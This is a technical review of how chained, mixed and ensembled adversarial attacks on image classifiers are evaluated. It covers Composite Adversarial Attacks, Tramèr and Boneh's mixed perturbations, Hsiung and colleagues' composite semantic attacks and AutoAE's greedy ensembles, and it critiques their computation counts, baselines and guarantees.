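After each stage, a re-projection step clips or rescales the accumulated change if it exceeds the overall limit. If one stage raises a pixel by 6/255 and the next by another 5/255, re-projection under a limit of 8/255 cuts the total from 11/255 to 8/255.

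The search looks for the policy with the lowest value of

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\sum_{x}\,[F(s(x)) \neq y] \;+\; \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{N} t_i$$

where F is the classifier and y the correct label. The first sum counts the images that the policy fools, and the second adds a penalty for computation. For l∞, Mao and colleagues set α to "10e-4", or 0.001. Taken literally, 1,000 extra steps would then cost as much as failing on one more image out of the 4,000 used in the search, which is hardly a penalty at all. The formula also counts steps rather than gradients. A MultiTargeted step with nine targets needs nine gradients but adds only one step to the penalty, so a search that followed the formula exactly would have favoured MultiTargeted.

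The search uses NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for problems with more than one objective. It favours policies that no other policy beats on both strength and computation. It starts with 20 random policies and produces 10 new ones in each of 40 generations by combining parts of existing policies and changing some settings at random, so it tests about 420 policies. It scores them on 4,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Mao and colleagues then evaluate the chosen policy on the 10,000 test images, so their reported results come from images that weren't used to choose it.

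Composite Adversarial Attacks uses the search in two ways. A direct search looks for a chain against the model under test. A transferred chain is the best one found in a single search against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a standard network design, and is then applied unchanged to other models.

### Why a later attack may gain from an earlier one

Mao and colleagues argue that an attack works better from a point near the decision boundary than from the original image. Suppose the correct class leads its closest rival by 5 logits, and the first attack reduces that lead to 0.3 before it gets stuck. The next attack only has to close the remaining 0.3, and if it uses a different loss function, it may not get stuck in the same place. But if the first attack has moved the image towards a class it can't reach within the perturbation limit, the next attack may have to undo that change before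 it can make progress towards another class.

To illustrate the idea, Mao and colleagues combine FGSM with a spatial attack, which rotates and shifts the image. Accuracy falls from 90% on clean images to 65% under the better single attack, 56% under the ensemble and 30% under the chain. But the chain alters the image more than either attack does alone, and no shared norm limit caps the total change. Under an l∞ or l2 limit, re-projection removes this advantage, and the chain's only remaining advantage is a better starting point for its second attack. The chain's 26-point gain over the ensemble is therefore a poor guide to the norm-limited results, where the largest such gain is about one point.

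### Single attack, ensemble and chain on CIFAR-10

The main comparison covers seven published defences at the l∞ limit of 8/255. The table shows robust accuracy as a percentage, and its second column shows Mao and colleagues' own count of gradient evaluations per image. They give no count for the directly searched chains, which differ from model to model.

| Attack | Gradient evaluations | AdvTrain | TRADES | AdvPT | MMA | JEM | PCL | Semi-Adv |
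|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single attack | 900 | 50.12 | 52.01 | 55.23 | 41.85 | 9.12 | 0.84 | 60.74 |
| Ensemble | 800 | 49.58 | 51.51 | 55.02 | 41.56 | 8.33 | 0.73 | 60.12 |
| Transferred chain | 800 | 49.18 | 51.19 | 54.82 | 40.87 | 7.47 | 0.00 | 59.45 |
| Directly searched chain | not given | 49.18 | 51.10 | 54.69 | 40.69 | 7.28 | 0.00 | 59.38 |
| AutoAttack | 4,850 | 49.25 | 51.28 | 54.92 | 41.44 | 8.15 | 0.28 | 59.53 |

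The best single attack in the pool is MultiTargeted with 100 steps for each of nine targets, or 900 gradient evaluations. The ensemble combines MultiTargeted, PGD and the CW attack. The transferred chain runs MultiTargeted for 50 steps, MultiTargeted again for 25 and the CW attack for 125, all at the full 8/255. With nine targets in each MultiTargeted run, the chain uses 450 + 225 + 125 = 800 gradient evaluations.

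On every model, the ensemble beats the best single attack and the chain beats the ensemble. The transferred chain's median advantage is 0.94 points over the single attack, 0.67 over the ensemble and 0.10 over AutoAttack. On AdvTrain, it succeeds on 94 more of the 10,000 test images than the single attack, 40 more than the ensemble and seven more than AutoAttack. Searching again for each model lowers robust accuracy by only another 0.09 points on average.

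Mao and colleagues give a figure of 4,850 for AutoAttack, which is half of its roughly 9,700 forward and backward passes. They seem to have counted each pair of passes as one gradient evaluation, which gives Square Attack's queries a reasonable weight. The claim that the chain is six times faster probably comes from the same count, since 4,850 is about six times 800. They publish search times but no running times for the attacks.

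### The chain contains an ensemble

Mao and colleagues score a chain by pooling the result from its final image with the results of its "sub-policies", the shorter chains that remain when one or more stages do nothing. A three-stage chain has seven results to pool, including that of the full chain.

Their released evaluation script, *test_attacker.py*, runs five of the seven. It runs the opening MultiTargeted attack on the clean image, then runs each later stage twice, once from the clean image and once from the previous stage's output. The attack succeeds on an image if any of the five runs fools the model. The extra runs from the clean image protect against a bad starting point from the previous stage, but they take more computation. By Mao and colleagues' counting method, the five runs take 450 + 2 × 225 + 2 × 125 = 1,150 gradient evaluations. The script doesn't skip images on which an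 earlier run has already succeeded, so it uses all 1,150 on every image that the model first classifies correctly. Running all seven would take 1,400.

If the published figures come from this procedure, the chain used 44% more computation than the ensemble and 28% more than the single attack. It would still use less computation than AutoAttack, but about a quarter as much rather than a sixth.

Three of the five runs start from the clean image, so they form an ordinary ensemble, which takes 800 gradient evaluations. Mao and colleagues don't report the robust accuracy under those three runs, which would show how much the two chained runs add. The ensemble they do report uses PGD instead of the second MultiTargeted run, so its 0.40-point deficit on AdvTrain reflects its different components as well as the lack of chaining.

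Pooling can also inflate the result on a model whose answers vary randomly. The chain's largest advantages over both the ensemble and AutoAttack are on JEM. The JEM figures for AutoAttack and FAB match those Croce and Hein report for a version with a random component. If Mao and colleagues attacked that version, some of the extra successes may be due to chance.

### A stronger single attack from outside the pool

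Mao and colleagues could only pick their best single attack from their own pool, which doesn't include targeted APGD, AutoAttack's strongest component on CIFAR-10. We can add targeted APGD to the comparison using Croce and Hein's results, as long as the models are the same.

AdvTrain is almost certainly the model that Croce and Hein list under Engstrom et al., since its accuracy is 49.81% under FAB and 49.25% under AutoAttack in both sets of results. Mao and colleagues label it with Mądry and colleagues' training method, but the model Croce and Hein list under Mądry's name has 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack. The figures for AdvPT, MMA, PCL and Semi-Adv also match Croce and Hein's exactly. The next table omits TRADES, whose figures don't match, and JEM, on which Croce and Hein didn't run the targeted attack.

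| Model | MultiTargeted (900) | Targeted APGD (900) | Transferred chain | Gain over MultiTargeted | Gain over targeted APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvTrain | 50.12 | 49.32 | 49.18 | 0.94 | 0.14 |
| AdvPT | 55.23 | 54.94 | 54.82 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Semi-Adv | 60.74 | 59.54 | 59.45 | 1.29 | 0.09 |
| MMA | 41.85 | 41.74 | 40.87 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| PCL | 0.84 | 1.13 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 1.13 |

On AdvTrain, AdvPT and Semi-Adv, comparing the chain with the stronger baseline reduces its gain by 71% to 93%, leaving an advantage of 9 to 14 images in 10,000. The chain may also have used 28% more computation. Targeted APGD alone also beats Mao and colleagues' three-attack ensemble on these models.

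MultiTargeted and targeted APGD both aim at nine classes, take 100 steps towards each and adapt the step size. They differ in the loss function and implementation details, which changes the result on AdvTrain by 0.80 points, twice the gap between the chain and the ensemble. Adding targeted APGD to the pool might also have produced a stronger chain. Mao and colleagues consider a well-chosen pool critical to the method.

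The results on MMA and PCL are better evidence for the chain. On MMA, it lowers accuracy by 0.87 points more than targeted APGD and 0.57 points more than full AutoAttack. A single attack with a larger budget might have fooled the model on some of those extra images, but choosing a different AutoAttack component as the baseline would not explain the gain. AutoAttack had already broken PCL, leaving 28 of 10,000 images correctly classified, and the chain fools the model on those too.

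### Restarts and similar losses

Some of the gain may come from repeating an attack. The chain runs MultiTargeted twice, and the released script does the second run both as a continuation of the earlier search and as a new attack on the clean image.

Mao and colleagues attribute the chain's success partly to variety, because the CW attack uses a margin loss while the other attacks use cross-entropy. But their appendix defines MultiTargeted's loss as the target class's logit minus the correct class's logit, which is also a margin, so the winning chain contains no cross-entropy attack. Apart from a floor on its value, the CW loss is the largest of these differences across the nine incorrect classes. The chain's final stage therefore maximizes whichever MultiTargeted objective is currently largest.

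Restarts probably don't explain the whole 0.94-point gain over MultiTargeted on AdvTrain. APGD with the cross-entropy loss left this model at 51.72% from one start in Croce and Hein's test and at 51.27% from ten starts in Mao and colleagues' test. Nine extra starts gained 0.45 points, so one extra start would probably gain less, although the effect of restarts may differ for a margin loss. Running MultiTargeted alone from two starts, with 64 steps per target each time, would test the restart explanation directly and use almost exactly 1,150 gradient evaluations, but the published results don't include this test.

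The search gained little in a separate experiment where its pool lacked MultiTargeted. The attacker had to make the model choose one particular wrong class, and Mao and colleagues removed MultiTargeted because it doesn't apply to that task. The search found chains made entirely of PGD and MI stages. Compared with plain PGD, they raised the success rate from 10.29% to 10.45% on AdvTrain, from 7.39% to 7.54% on TRADES and from 6.34% to 6.59% on AdvPT. Mao and colleagues had noticed that combining MI with PGD seldom helps much, because the two use the same principle and the same loss.

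### Results under l2 and on ImageNet

For l2, the transferred chain has 100 steps of MultiTargeted, 125 of PGD and 1,000 of DDN. One pass takes 2,025 gradient evaluations, and running the later stages twice, as the script does, would bring the total to 3,150. (The script gives PGD only 25 steps.) At the CIFAR-10 limit of 0.5, the chain reduces AdvTrain's accuracy to 69.22% and MMA's to 65.98%. In Croce and Hein's results, targeted APGD reduced what appear to be the same models to 69.24% and 66.09% with 900 gradient evaluations, and the rest of AutoAttack did not lower accuracy further. So the chain fools two more images in 10,000 on AdvTrain and 11 more on MMA, but needs more than twice as many gradient evaluations.

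The gains on ImageNet are larger. Under an l∞ limit of 4/255, AutoAttack reduced an adversarially trained model's accuracy to 40.03%, the transferred chain to 38.30%, and a directly searched chain to 38.21%. On a model with feature denoising, the corresponding figures were 21.54%, 19.41% and 19.27%. Under l2, the transferred chain reduced accuracy by 1.12 percentage points more than AutoAttack on one model and 0.16 more on another. Mao and colleagues suggest that chains can help more on ImageNet because it has more classes and larger images, and because the component attacks produce more varied adversarial examples there.

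The ImageNet comparison doesn't include MultiTargeted alone or an ensemble of attacks from the same pool, so the advantage over AutoAttack could come from a stronger component attack rather than from chaining. The directly searched l∞ chain uses about 1,500 gradient evaluations in a single pass, nearly twice as many as the transferred chain, and gains only 0.09 points over it.

The ImageNet figures also have problems. Mao and colleagues evaluated 1,000 images, so accuracies from a single test should be multiples of 0.1%, but most of theirs aren't. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack at the same l∞ limit on an adversarially trained ImageNet model by Engstrom et al. and reduced its accuracy to 27.6%. If Mao and colleagues used the same model, that run left accuracy more than 10 points lower than their chain did. Otherwise, there is no independent figure for their baseline. The CIFAR-10 results are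 more reliable because most of their baselines match Croce and Hein's exactly.

### How well a chain transfers

If a chain works on many models, the search for it only has to be run once. Mao and colleagues tested whether their chain transfers by applying the one they had found on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 to three other network designs and three other datasets. All six models had undergone adversarial training.

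| Design or dataset | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Transferred chain's gain over AutoAttack (points) | Further gain from a new search (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 42.41 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| DenseNet | 50.27 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| Inception | 48.12 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| SVHN | 56.36 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| MNIST | 88.61 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.84 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The transferred chain beats AutoAttack on all six by 0.19 to 0.45 points, and a new search improves on it by at most 0.17 points. On DenseNet, the new search found the same chain. The new search produced a chain with a gradient-free attack, SPSA, only on MNIST, which fits Square Attack's strength on that dataset.

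The table is good evidence that the chain transfers across network designs and datasets, but all six models use the same type of defence, and Mao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee transfer across defences. The main CIFAR-10 comparison is more encouraging, since the same chain beat AutoAttack on all seven defences. But it doesn't include a model like the k-winners-take-all one, where AutoAttack depended on Square. The transferred chain uses gradients at every stage, so it would have no gradient-free attack to fall back on against such a model.

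Mao and colleagues also searched for chains whose adversarial examples carry over to a second model that the attacker can't inspect. They made examples on one network design and tested them on another, in six pairings. On average, the ensemble lowered accuracy by 1.3 points more than the best single attack did, and the chain lowered it by only another 0.25 points. In one pairing the ensemble beat the chain. The chains for this task were quite different, in that each began with one small FGSM step and then relied mostly on MI. Strong white-box attacks may fit the first model too closely for their examples to fool another.

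### Longer chains and other search methods

Mao and colleagues compared the best chains of one, two, three, five and seven stages and found that longer chains were stronger under l∞, l2 and unrestricted attacks. Length mattered least under l2, where they concede that adding attacks "just means more optimization steps".

The two-stage l∞ chain in "Composite Adversarial Attacks" is some of the best evidence for combining attacks. It runs MultiTargeted for 50 steps and the CW attack for 100, which takes 550 gradient evaluations, or 650 if the CW attack runs from both starting points. It beats the one-stage chain, MultiTargeted for 100 steps, which takes 900 evaluations, so more computation can't explain the gain. But the two attacks might have done equally well as an ensemble, and the single attack they beat is weaker than targeted APGD.

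The stages added after the third are less substantial. The five-stage chain ends with 25 steps of PGD at 2/255 and one FGSM step at 1/255, which together use 26 of the chain's 801 gradient evaluations in a single pass. The seven-stage chain uses more than 1,000 evaluations, so its strength may come partly from the longer search.

The choice of search method made a larger difference. NSGA-II lowered accuracy to 49.18% in three GPU-days. Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model to choose the next policy to test, reached 50.02% in five GPU-days, and reinforcement learning reached 51.44% in the same time. Random search tried 100 policies in eight hours, and the best left accuracy at 52.09%. MultiTargeted alone reaches 50.12%, and every search could have selected it by leaving the other stages empty. Random search and reinforcement learning produced chains weaker than this single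 attack from their own pool. Chaining alone doesn't help if the attacks are weak or badly tuned.

Random search also had much less time. At the same rate on one GPU, it could have tried 900 policies in three days, compared with about 420 for NSGA-II. Its result is also odd. If it drew attacks and magnitudes evenly, about five of its 100 policies should have included MultiTargeted at the full 8/255. With pooled outputs, any of those should have come close to MultiTargeted's own result. Perhaps Mao and colleagues didn't pool outputs during the random search, or didn't draw settings evenly.

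### The search is not in the budget

The count of 800 gradient evaluations covers only the finished chain and excludes the three GPU-days of search. Mao and colleagues give no count for the directly searched chains. Liu and colleagues also object that users have to set α and the chain length themselves.

By a rough calculation, an evaluator would have to reuse the chain on about 33 models to save as much computation as the search used. If the average candidate used as much computation as the winner, testing 420 policies on 4,000 images took about 1.3 billion gradient evaluations. On a test set of 10,000 images, the transferred chain uses about 40 million fewer than AutoAttack for each model. The number of models rises to about 52 if both the search and the final evaluation used the 1,150-evaluation procedure. Searching directly on one model takes far more computation than running AutoAttack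 on it, and on CIFAR-10 it improved on the transferred chain by less than 0.2 points.

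## Chaining different kinds of image change

Under a shared l∞ or l2 limit, a chain can produce only images that a single attack could also have produced. A chain can go beyond what any one of its stages could produce if the stages make different kinds of change, such as rotating the image, shifting its colours, blurring it and adding small pixel noise. These changes have no common measure of size, so each stage usually has its own limit.

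When a chain of different image changes beats its components, the reason may be a wider threat model rather than a better search. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022), for example, lets an attacker add up to 0.2 to every pixel value (brightness) and multiply every value by up to 1.3 (contrast), on a scale from 0 to 1. A pixel at 0.5 can rise to 0.70 through brightness alone and 0.65 through contrast alone, but it can reach 0.85 through contrast followed by brightness and 0.91 through brightness followed by contrast. Neither attack alone can reach those last two values however long it runs, so giving the best single attack more computation won't close the gap.

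### The Bird-and-Bicycle experiment

Mixed chains produced the most dramatic result in *Composite Adversarial Attacks*, on Bird-and-Bicycle, a benchmark where a model must tell photographs of birds from those of bicycles. The benchmark belongs to a contest proposed in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), where attackers may change an image in any way as long as people can still clearly see which object it shows. The organisers planned a warm-up with a few fixed attacks and expected many defences to over-fit to those attacks, by design or by accident.

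Mao and colleagues took their 19 component attacks from the contest, so that the defences would be tested only on familiar attacks. Seventeen are common corruptions, such as fog, blur and lower contrast, at the mildest severity. A spatial attack tries 125 combinations of shifts (up to 5 along each axis, presumably in pixels) and rotations (up to 30 degrees). The last is SPSA, which can change each pixel value by up to 16/255 in 100 steps. The genetic search kept these strengths fixed and chose only the attacks and their order. Each of the three stages can hold any of the 19 attacks or be left empty, which gives 8,000 possible chains.

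LLR and TRADESv2, the two defences at the top of the contest's leaderboard, had nearly 100% robust accuracy against each component attack alone, but around zero against a chain found by search. An ensemble of the same attacks could not have done this, because it succeeds only on images where at least one attack succeeds alone, and there were almost none.

The chain that Mao and colleagues list as the best applies fog twice, then SPSA. Each stage obeys its own limit, but the second layer of fog takes the image beyond anything in the single-corruption test. SPSA can then move each pixel by up to 16/255 from its foggy value, not its original one. The chain as a whole has no norm limit, so no re-projection step undoes this.

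Mao and colleagues conclude that the defences severely over-fit to single attacks, as the contest's organisers had predicted. They may well be right, but the defences had handled mild fog, and noise on clear images, while the chain tests them on noisy images in thicker fog. Mao and colleagues don't report a comparison with heavier fog alone, or with SPSA at a larger limit, which would show whether mixing matters or whether any change of that size would have the same effect. They also rely on sample images, rather than a panel of human judges, to show that the pictures stay recognisable.

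The figures before and after may not cover the same images either. TRADESv2 scored 99.5% against the spatial attack, which is impossible on the 250 test images but equals 199 out of 200. The contest let models abstain on some images, which might account for the missing 50. Leaving out those images could explain a difference of at most about 20 points, far less than the observed drop.

### Mixing under a shared limit

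A fairer test would make the stages share one limit, so that an attacker who uses half of the permitted rotation has only half of the permitted noise left. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, analyse this case. They compare an attacker who picks the single most damaging type of change for each image, which amounts to an ensemble with one attack per type, with an attacker who mixes two types within the same image. If S₁ and S₂ are the sets of permitted changes of each type, the mixing attacker can use

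$$S_{\text{mix}} = \{\, r_1 + r_2 \;:\; r_1 \in \beta S_1,\;\; r_2 \in (1-\beta) S_2,\;\; 0 \le \beta \le 1 \,\}$$

where β divides the limit between the types and can differ from image to image. (For rotations, the plus sign means applying one change after the other.) Setting β to 0 or 1 gives a single type, so mixing can never be weaker. The question is when it is strictly stronger.

Mixing two kinds of pixel noise is no more effective than using the stronger kind alone against a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Suppose full-strength l∞ noise can lower the score by 5, and full-strength l1 noise, which limits the sum of all pixel changes, can lower it by 4. The effect of noise on a linear score is proportional to its size, so combining the two at half strength lowers the score by 4.5, and no mixture lowers it by more than 5. The same argument holds for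 any model that is close to linear within both limits.

This argument fails for rotations because a small one can do as much damage as a large one. In the simplified data that Tramèr and Boneh use, one feature is especially informative, and a rotation or shift moves it to one of N positions. If one unit is the most that full-strength noise can lower the model's score, the proof constructs an input with a score of 1.1, which either full-strength noise or the most damaging rotation lowers to 0.1. Neither changes the model's answer alone. But that rotation needs only 2/N of the rotation limit. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 49, which leaves 96% of the noise limit available. Using both lowers the score to 1.1 − 1 − 0.96 = −0.86, and the model gets the answer wrong.

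This proves that mixing is strictly stronger for linear classifiers that give every feature a positive weight and the informative one the largest. It doesn't tell us how many inputs behave this way. Tramèr and Boneh measured that on 1,000 test images per dataset, using neural networks that they had trained on the worst type of change for each image:

| Dataset | Types of change | Robust accuracy, worst type per image (%) | Robust accuracy, mixed types (%) | Gap (points) |
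|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | l∞ noise; rotation and shift | 83.8 | 62.6 | 21.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | l∞ noise; rotation and shift | 65.7 | 56.0 | 9.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | l∞ noise; l1 noise | 61.1 | 58.0 | 3.1 |

The mixed attack with rotations tries random transformations, runs a noise attack on each and keeps the worst result. These extra attempts could account for some of the gain, but they are unlikely to explain gaps of 10 and 21 points because the baseline was already thorough. It included 100 steps of PGD with 40 restarts on MNIST or 20 on CIFAR-10, and it checked all the small rotations and shifts on a grid. (*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) says that Tramèr and Boneh mention no restarts and suggests that using them might lower the baseline accuracies, but Tramèr and Boneh's paper does list restarts.) Most of the gain probably comes from images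 that neither type of change can reach alone, even though the two types share a limit.

Tramèr and Boneh treat the 3.1-point gap for the two kinds of noise as consistent with the linear case, where there should be no gap. The gap is still a net 31 images in 1,000. They also prove that a non-linear model can have a real gap. In their example, each input has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, and at least 200 weak ones. The l∞ limit lets the attacker shift all the weak features but barely change the strong one. The l1 limit lets the attacker flip the strong feature but barely change the weak ones as a group. If the attacker can use only one type of change, a suitable classifier can keep its error rate to 35% or less. An attacker who combines them can use a third of the l1 limit to set the strong feature to zero and two-thirds of the l∞ limit to cancel the average signal in the weak ones.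 The input then contains no information about the label, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

Pooling types of change, which means trying each separately and counting the worst result for each image, lowers accuracy much less than mixing them. The CIFAR-10 model in the last row had 62.5% accuracy under l1 attacks alone and 61.1% under the worst type for each image. A model trained only against l∞ noise had 71.0% accuracy under l∞ attacks and 16.4% under l1 attacks, and pooling the two left it at 16.4%. As with AutoAttack, most of the benefit of an ensemble came from including the right attack.

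### Tuning and ordering six changes

Hsiung and colleagues chain up to six changes, and each can use its full range regardless of how much the others change the image. An attacker can adjust brightness and contrast, shift the hue anywhere on the colour wheel, multiply the saturation by 0.7 to 1.3, rotate the image by up to 10 degrees, and add l∞ noise of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or 4/255 on ImageNet. They call the first five changes "semantic" because the result still looks like a natural picture of the same object.

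Each semantic change has one number to tune. The attack starts from a random value in the permitted range and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to that number. It then moves the number a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, and clips it if it leaves the range. After ten steps, the next change starts from the altered image. With all six changes in a scheduled order, tuning one at a time succeeded on 95.8% of the CIFAR-10 images that an l∞-trained model classified correctly before the attack, while tuning them all together succeeded on only 72.0%.

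Six changes can go in 720 different orders. To choose among them, Hsiung and colleagues use a matrix of weights Z, with a row for each position in the chain and a column for each change. Every row and column adds up to one. At each position i, the method applies all n changes separately to the current image and blends the results using that row's weights:

$$x^{i} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} z_{ij}\, A_j\!\left(x^{i-1};\, \delta_j\right), \qquad Z \leftarrow \mathcal{S}\!\left(\exp\!\left(Z + \frac{\partial L}{\partial Z}\right)\right)$$

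A_j is the j-th change, δ_j is its strength, and L is the loss on the final blended image. Blending makes the loss vary smoothly with the weights, so the gradient of the loss indicates which changes to move earlier or later. The operation S rescales the rows and columns in turn until each adds up to one again, and an assignment algorithm turns the weights into a single order. The attack repeats this for up to five rounds and stops as soon as it fools the model.

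The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for four CIFAR-10 models of the same design. Hsiung and colleagues trained the last two on composite changes.

| Attack | Standard training | l∞ training | Composite training, random order | Composite training, scheduled order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2 | 87.0 | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Hue | 81.8 | 70.8 | 81.2 | 80.6 |
| Saturation | 94.0 | 84.8 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
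| Rotation | 88.1 | 79.5 | 78.3 | 78.0 |
| Brightness | 92.1 | 77.0 | 80.1 | 80.4 |
| Contrast | 93.7 | 79.9 | 79.7 | 79.5 |
| l∞ noise (PGD) | 0.0 | 53.5 | 42.7 | 46.6 |
| l∞ noise (AutoAttack) | 0.0 | 49.2 | 38.7 | 41.9 |
| Five semantic changes, random order | 59.7 | 31.5 | 69.9 | 69.9 |
| Five semantic changes, scheduled order | 44.2 | 21.3 | 66.0 | 66.6 |
| All six changes, random order | 0.0 | 10.8 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
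| All six changes, scheduled order | 0.0 | 3.7 | 18.8 | 21.8 |

On the l∞-trained model, no ensemble of the same five semantic attacks could match the chain. Individually, the attacks succeed on 19.3%, 2.6%, 9.3%, 11.7% and 8.4% of the images that the model first classified correctly. Even if no two succeeded on the same image, an ensemble would reach only 51.3%, while the chain reaches 63.8% in random order and 75.5% in scheduled order. Longer runs of the single attacks probably wouldn't close this gap, because each searches over only one number. Most of the chain's advantage must come from producing images that the single attacks can't.

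The gain from scheduling, by contrast, comes from better search, because the random and scheduled chains work under the same threat model: they use the same changes and limits and can put them in any order. Scheduling lowers the l∞-trained model's accuracy by another 10.2 points with five changes and 7.1 with six. Hsiung and colleagues repeated the six-change test ten times and found a statistically significant difference for every model. Their published algorithm also draws a new random order in each round, so the random version isn't necessarily limited to one bad order. But scheduling takes extra computation. Using it during training raised this network's training time from about 16 hours to 28, and Hsiung and colleagues don't compare the two attacks at equal running time.

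Some of this gain may come from the order of the changes. Hsiung and colleagues report success rates for two-stage attacks in fixed orders on ImageNet, converted here to approximate robust accuracy. For an l∞-trained model, changing the contrast before adding noise leaves about 26% accuracy, while changing it afterwards leaves about 32%. The figures are 17% and 22% for hue, 25% and 30% for rotation, 27% and 31% for brightness, and 30% and 32% for saturation. Noise alone leaves 33.5%, so changing the contrast after the noise adds very little, probably because the attack fits the noise to one exact image and any later change disturbs that fit.

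Composite attacks might also rank models differently from AutoAttack. Hsiung and colleagues tested this on ten leading RobustBench models and found a rank correlation with AutoAttack of 0.36 for the random chain and 0.38 for the scheduled one. However, the two chains' rankings had a correlation of only 0.16 with each other. Two versions of one attack should agree more than that, so the ten models may be too few or too closely matched to rank reliably.

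### Training against several kinds of change

To make a model robust to composite changes, Hsiung and colleagues start with an l∞-trained model and continue training it on images altered by all six. This raises accuracy against the scheduled semantic chain from 21.3% to about 66%, and against all six changes from 3.7% to as much as 21.8%, but it lowers clean accuracy by about 5 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 7 to 11 points. The test uses the same changes and ranges as the training, so it doesn't measure robustness to an unfamiliar change such as fog.

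Testing one change at a time would have missed most of this improvement. The composite-trained models do slightly worse than the l∞-trained one against saturation, rotation or contrast alone, partly because their clean accuracy is lower.

Hsiung and colleagues also applied random semantic changes to the training images in advance, then used ordinary adversarial training. This takes less compute than composite training. On a larger network, it raised accuracy against the scheduled semantic chain from 8.1% to 47.5%, compared with 67.8% for composite training with random orders.

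Training against l∞ noise alone seems to make a model more vulnerable to semantic chains. In the table, the standard model keeps 44.2% accuracy against the scheduled semantic chain, more than twice that of the l∞-trained model. Tramèr and Boneh prove that such a conflict is unavoidable in their simplified data, where a classifier that resists small l∞ noise has to rely on the one feature that l1 noise or a rotation can destroy. The conflict is milder on real images, where their models trained against several types at once usually scored 5 to 10 points lower than separate models trained for each type.

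Their worst result was on MNIST, where a model trained against l∞, l1 and l2 noise kept only 52.4% accuracy. Gradient masking partly caused this and also made pooling attacks unusually useful. Three l1 attacks individually left this model with 69.6% to 72.1% accuracy, but pooling them left it with 62.6%, 7 points lower than the best single l1 attack, even without mixing noise types.

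## AutoAE: building an ensemble greedily under a step limit

Croce and Hein chose AutoAttack's components by hand, and Mao and colleagues used genetic search to find their chains. Liu and colleagues propose a simpler method, AutoAE, which starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds the attack that fools the most new images per step. Its ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on all 45 defences in the main test, though usually by only a few images in 10,000. AutoAE also has a mathematical guarantee, but it is weaker than it may seem.

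### How the greedy search works

AutoAE needs a pool of attacks, a model, a set of images that the model classifies correctly, and a limit on the total number of steps. Each candidate is an attack a paired with a step count t. In every round, AutoAE adds the pair with the highest value of

$$\frac{Q(E \oplus \langle a, t\rangle) - Q(E)}{t}$$

where E is the ensemble so far, Q is its success rate and ⊕ means adding a member. It stops when the best pair gains nothing or would exceed the step limit.

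Suppose there are 100 images and the candidates are attack A with 25 steps, attack A with 100 steps, and attack B with 50 steps. A fools 30 images in 25 steps, and those 30 plus another 10 in 100 steps. B fools 35 images, including 20 of A's first 30 but none of the other 10. The table shows how many new images each candidate would add per step.

| Candidate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
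| A, 25 steps | **1.2** | 0 | 0 |
| A, 100 steps | 0.4 | 0.1 | **0.1** |
| B, 50 steps | 0.7 | **0.3** | 0 |

AutoAE adds the short run of A, then B, then the long run of A. Together they fool 55 images in 175 steps. AutoAE then removes any run of an attack if the ensemble contains another run of the same attack with at least as many steps. Here it removes the short run of A, which reduces the total to 150 steps, and the ensemble still fools 55 images.

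Liu and colleagues say that the clean-up doesn't weaken the ensemble, but this is true only if a longer run succeeds on every image that a shorter one does. APGD adjusts its step sizes to the length of the run, so its 100-step run isn't a continuation of its 25-step run and could fail on an image where the shorter run succeeded.

### Why greedy selection has a guarantee

The guarantee relies on a property called monotone submodularity. The success rate is monotone if adding a member never lowers it. It is submodular if each new member gains no more when added to a large ensemble than when added to any part of that ensemble. In symbols, if F contains everything in E, then for any new pair p

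$$Q(E) \le Q(F), \qquad Q(F \oplus p) - Q(F) \;\le\; Q(E \oplus p) - Q(E)$$

The first condition holds because an image counts as fooled if any pair in the ensemble fools it. The second can be proved one image at a time. The new pair p adds an image to F only if p fools that image and nothing in F does. Then nothing in E fools it either, so p also adds the image to E. The gain for E is therefore at least as large as the gain for F. In the example, B adds 35 images to an empty ensemble but only 15 once the short run of A is in it.

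AutoAE's success rate is at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the highest success rate that any ensemble from the same pool could reach in the same number of steps.

To see why, suppose AutoAE's ensemble is currently behind Q* by a gap Δ. Adding the whole of the best ensemble would close the gap in T steps, an average gain of at least Δ/T per step. Because returns diminish, at least one pair in the best ensemble must gain that much per step when added alone. AutoAE picks the pair with the highest gain per step, so a pair with t steps closes at least a fraction t/T of the gap. After m rounds whose steps add up to T, the remaining gap is at most

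$$Q^{*}\prod_{j=1}^{m}\left(1-\frac{t_j}{T}\right) \;\le\; Q^{*}\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^{m} \;<\; \frac{Q^{*}}{e}$$

Liu and colleagues also give a guarantee about speed when there is no step limit. If the component attacks run in the order AutoAE added them and stop once one succeeds, the expected number of steps needed to fool the model on an image is at most four times the lowest possible.

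Streeter and Golovin, in *An Online Algorithm for Maximizing Submodular Functions*, prove both guarantees for the more general problem of dividing time among activities until one of them completes a job, for example among several solvers working on the same logic problem. They also show that guaranteeing a better ratio than 1 − 1/e or 4 is NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm can do it for every pool.

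### What the guarantees leave out

The guarantees apply only to the pool, images and model that AutoAE used to build the ensemble, so they don't cover other defences. A pool of weak attacks also has a low Q*.

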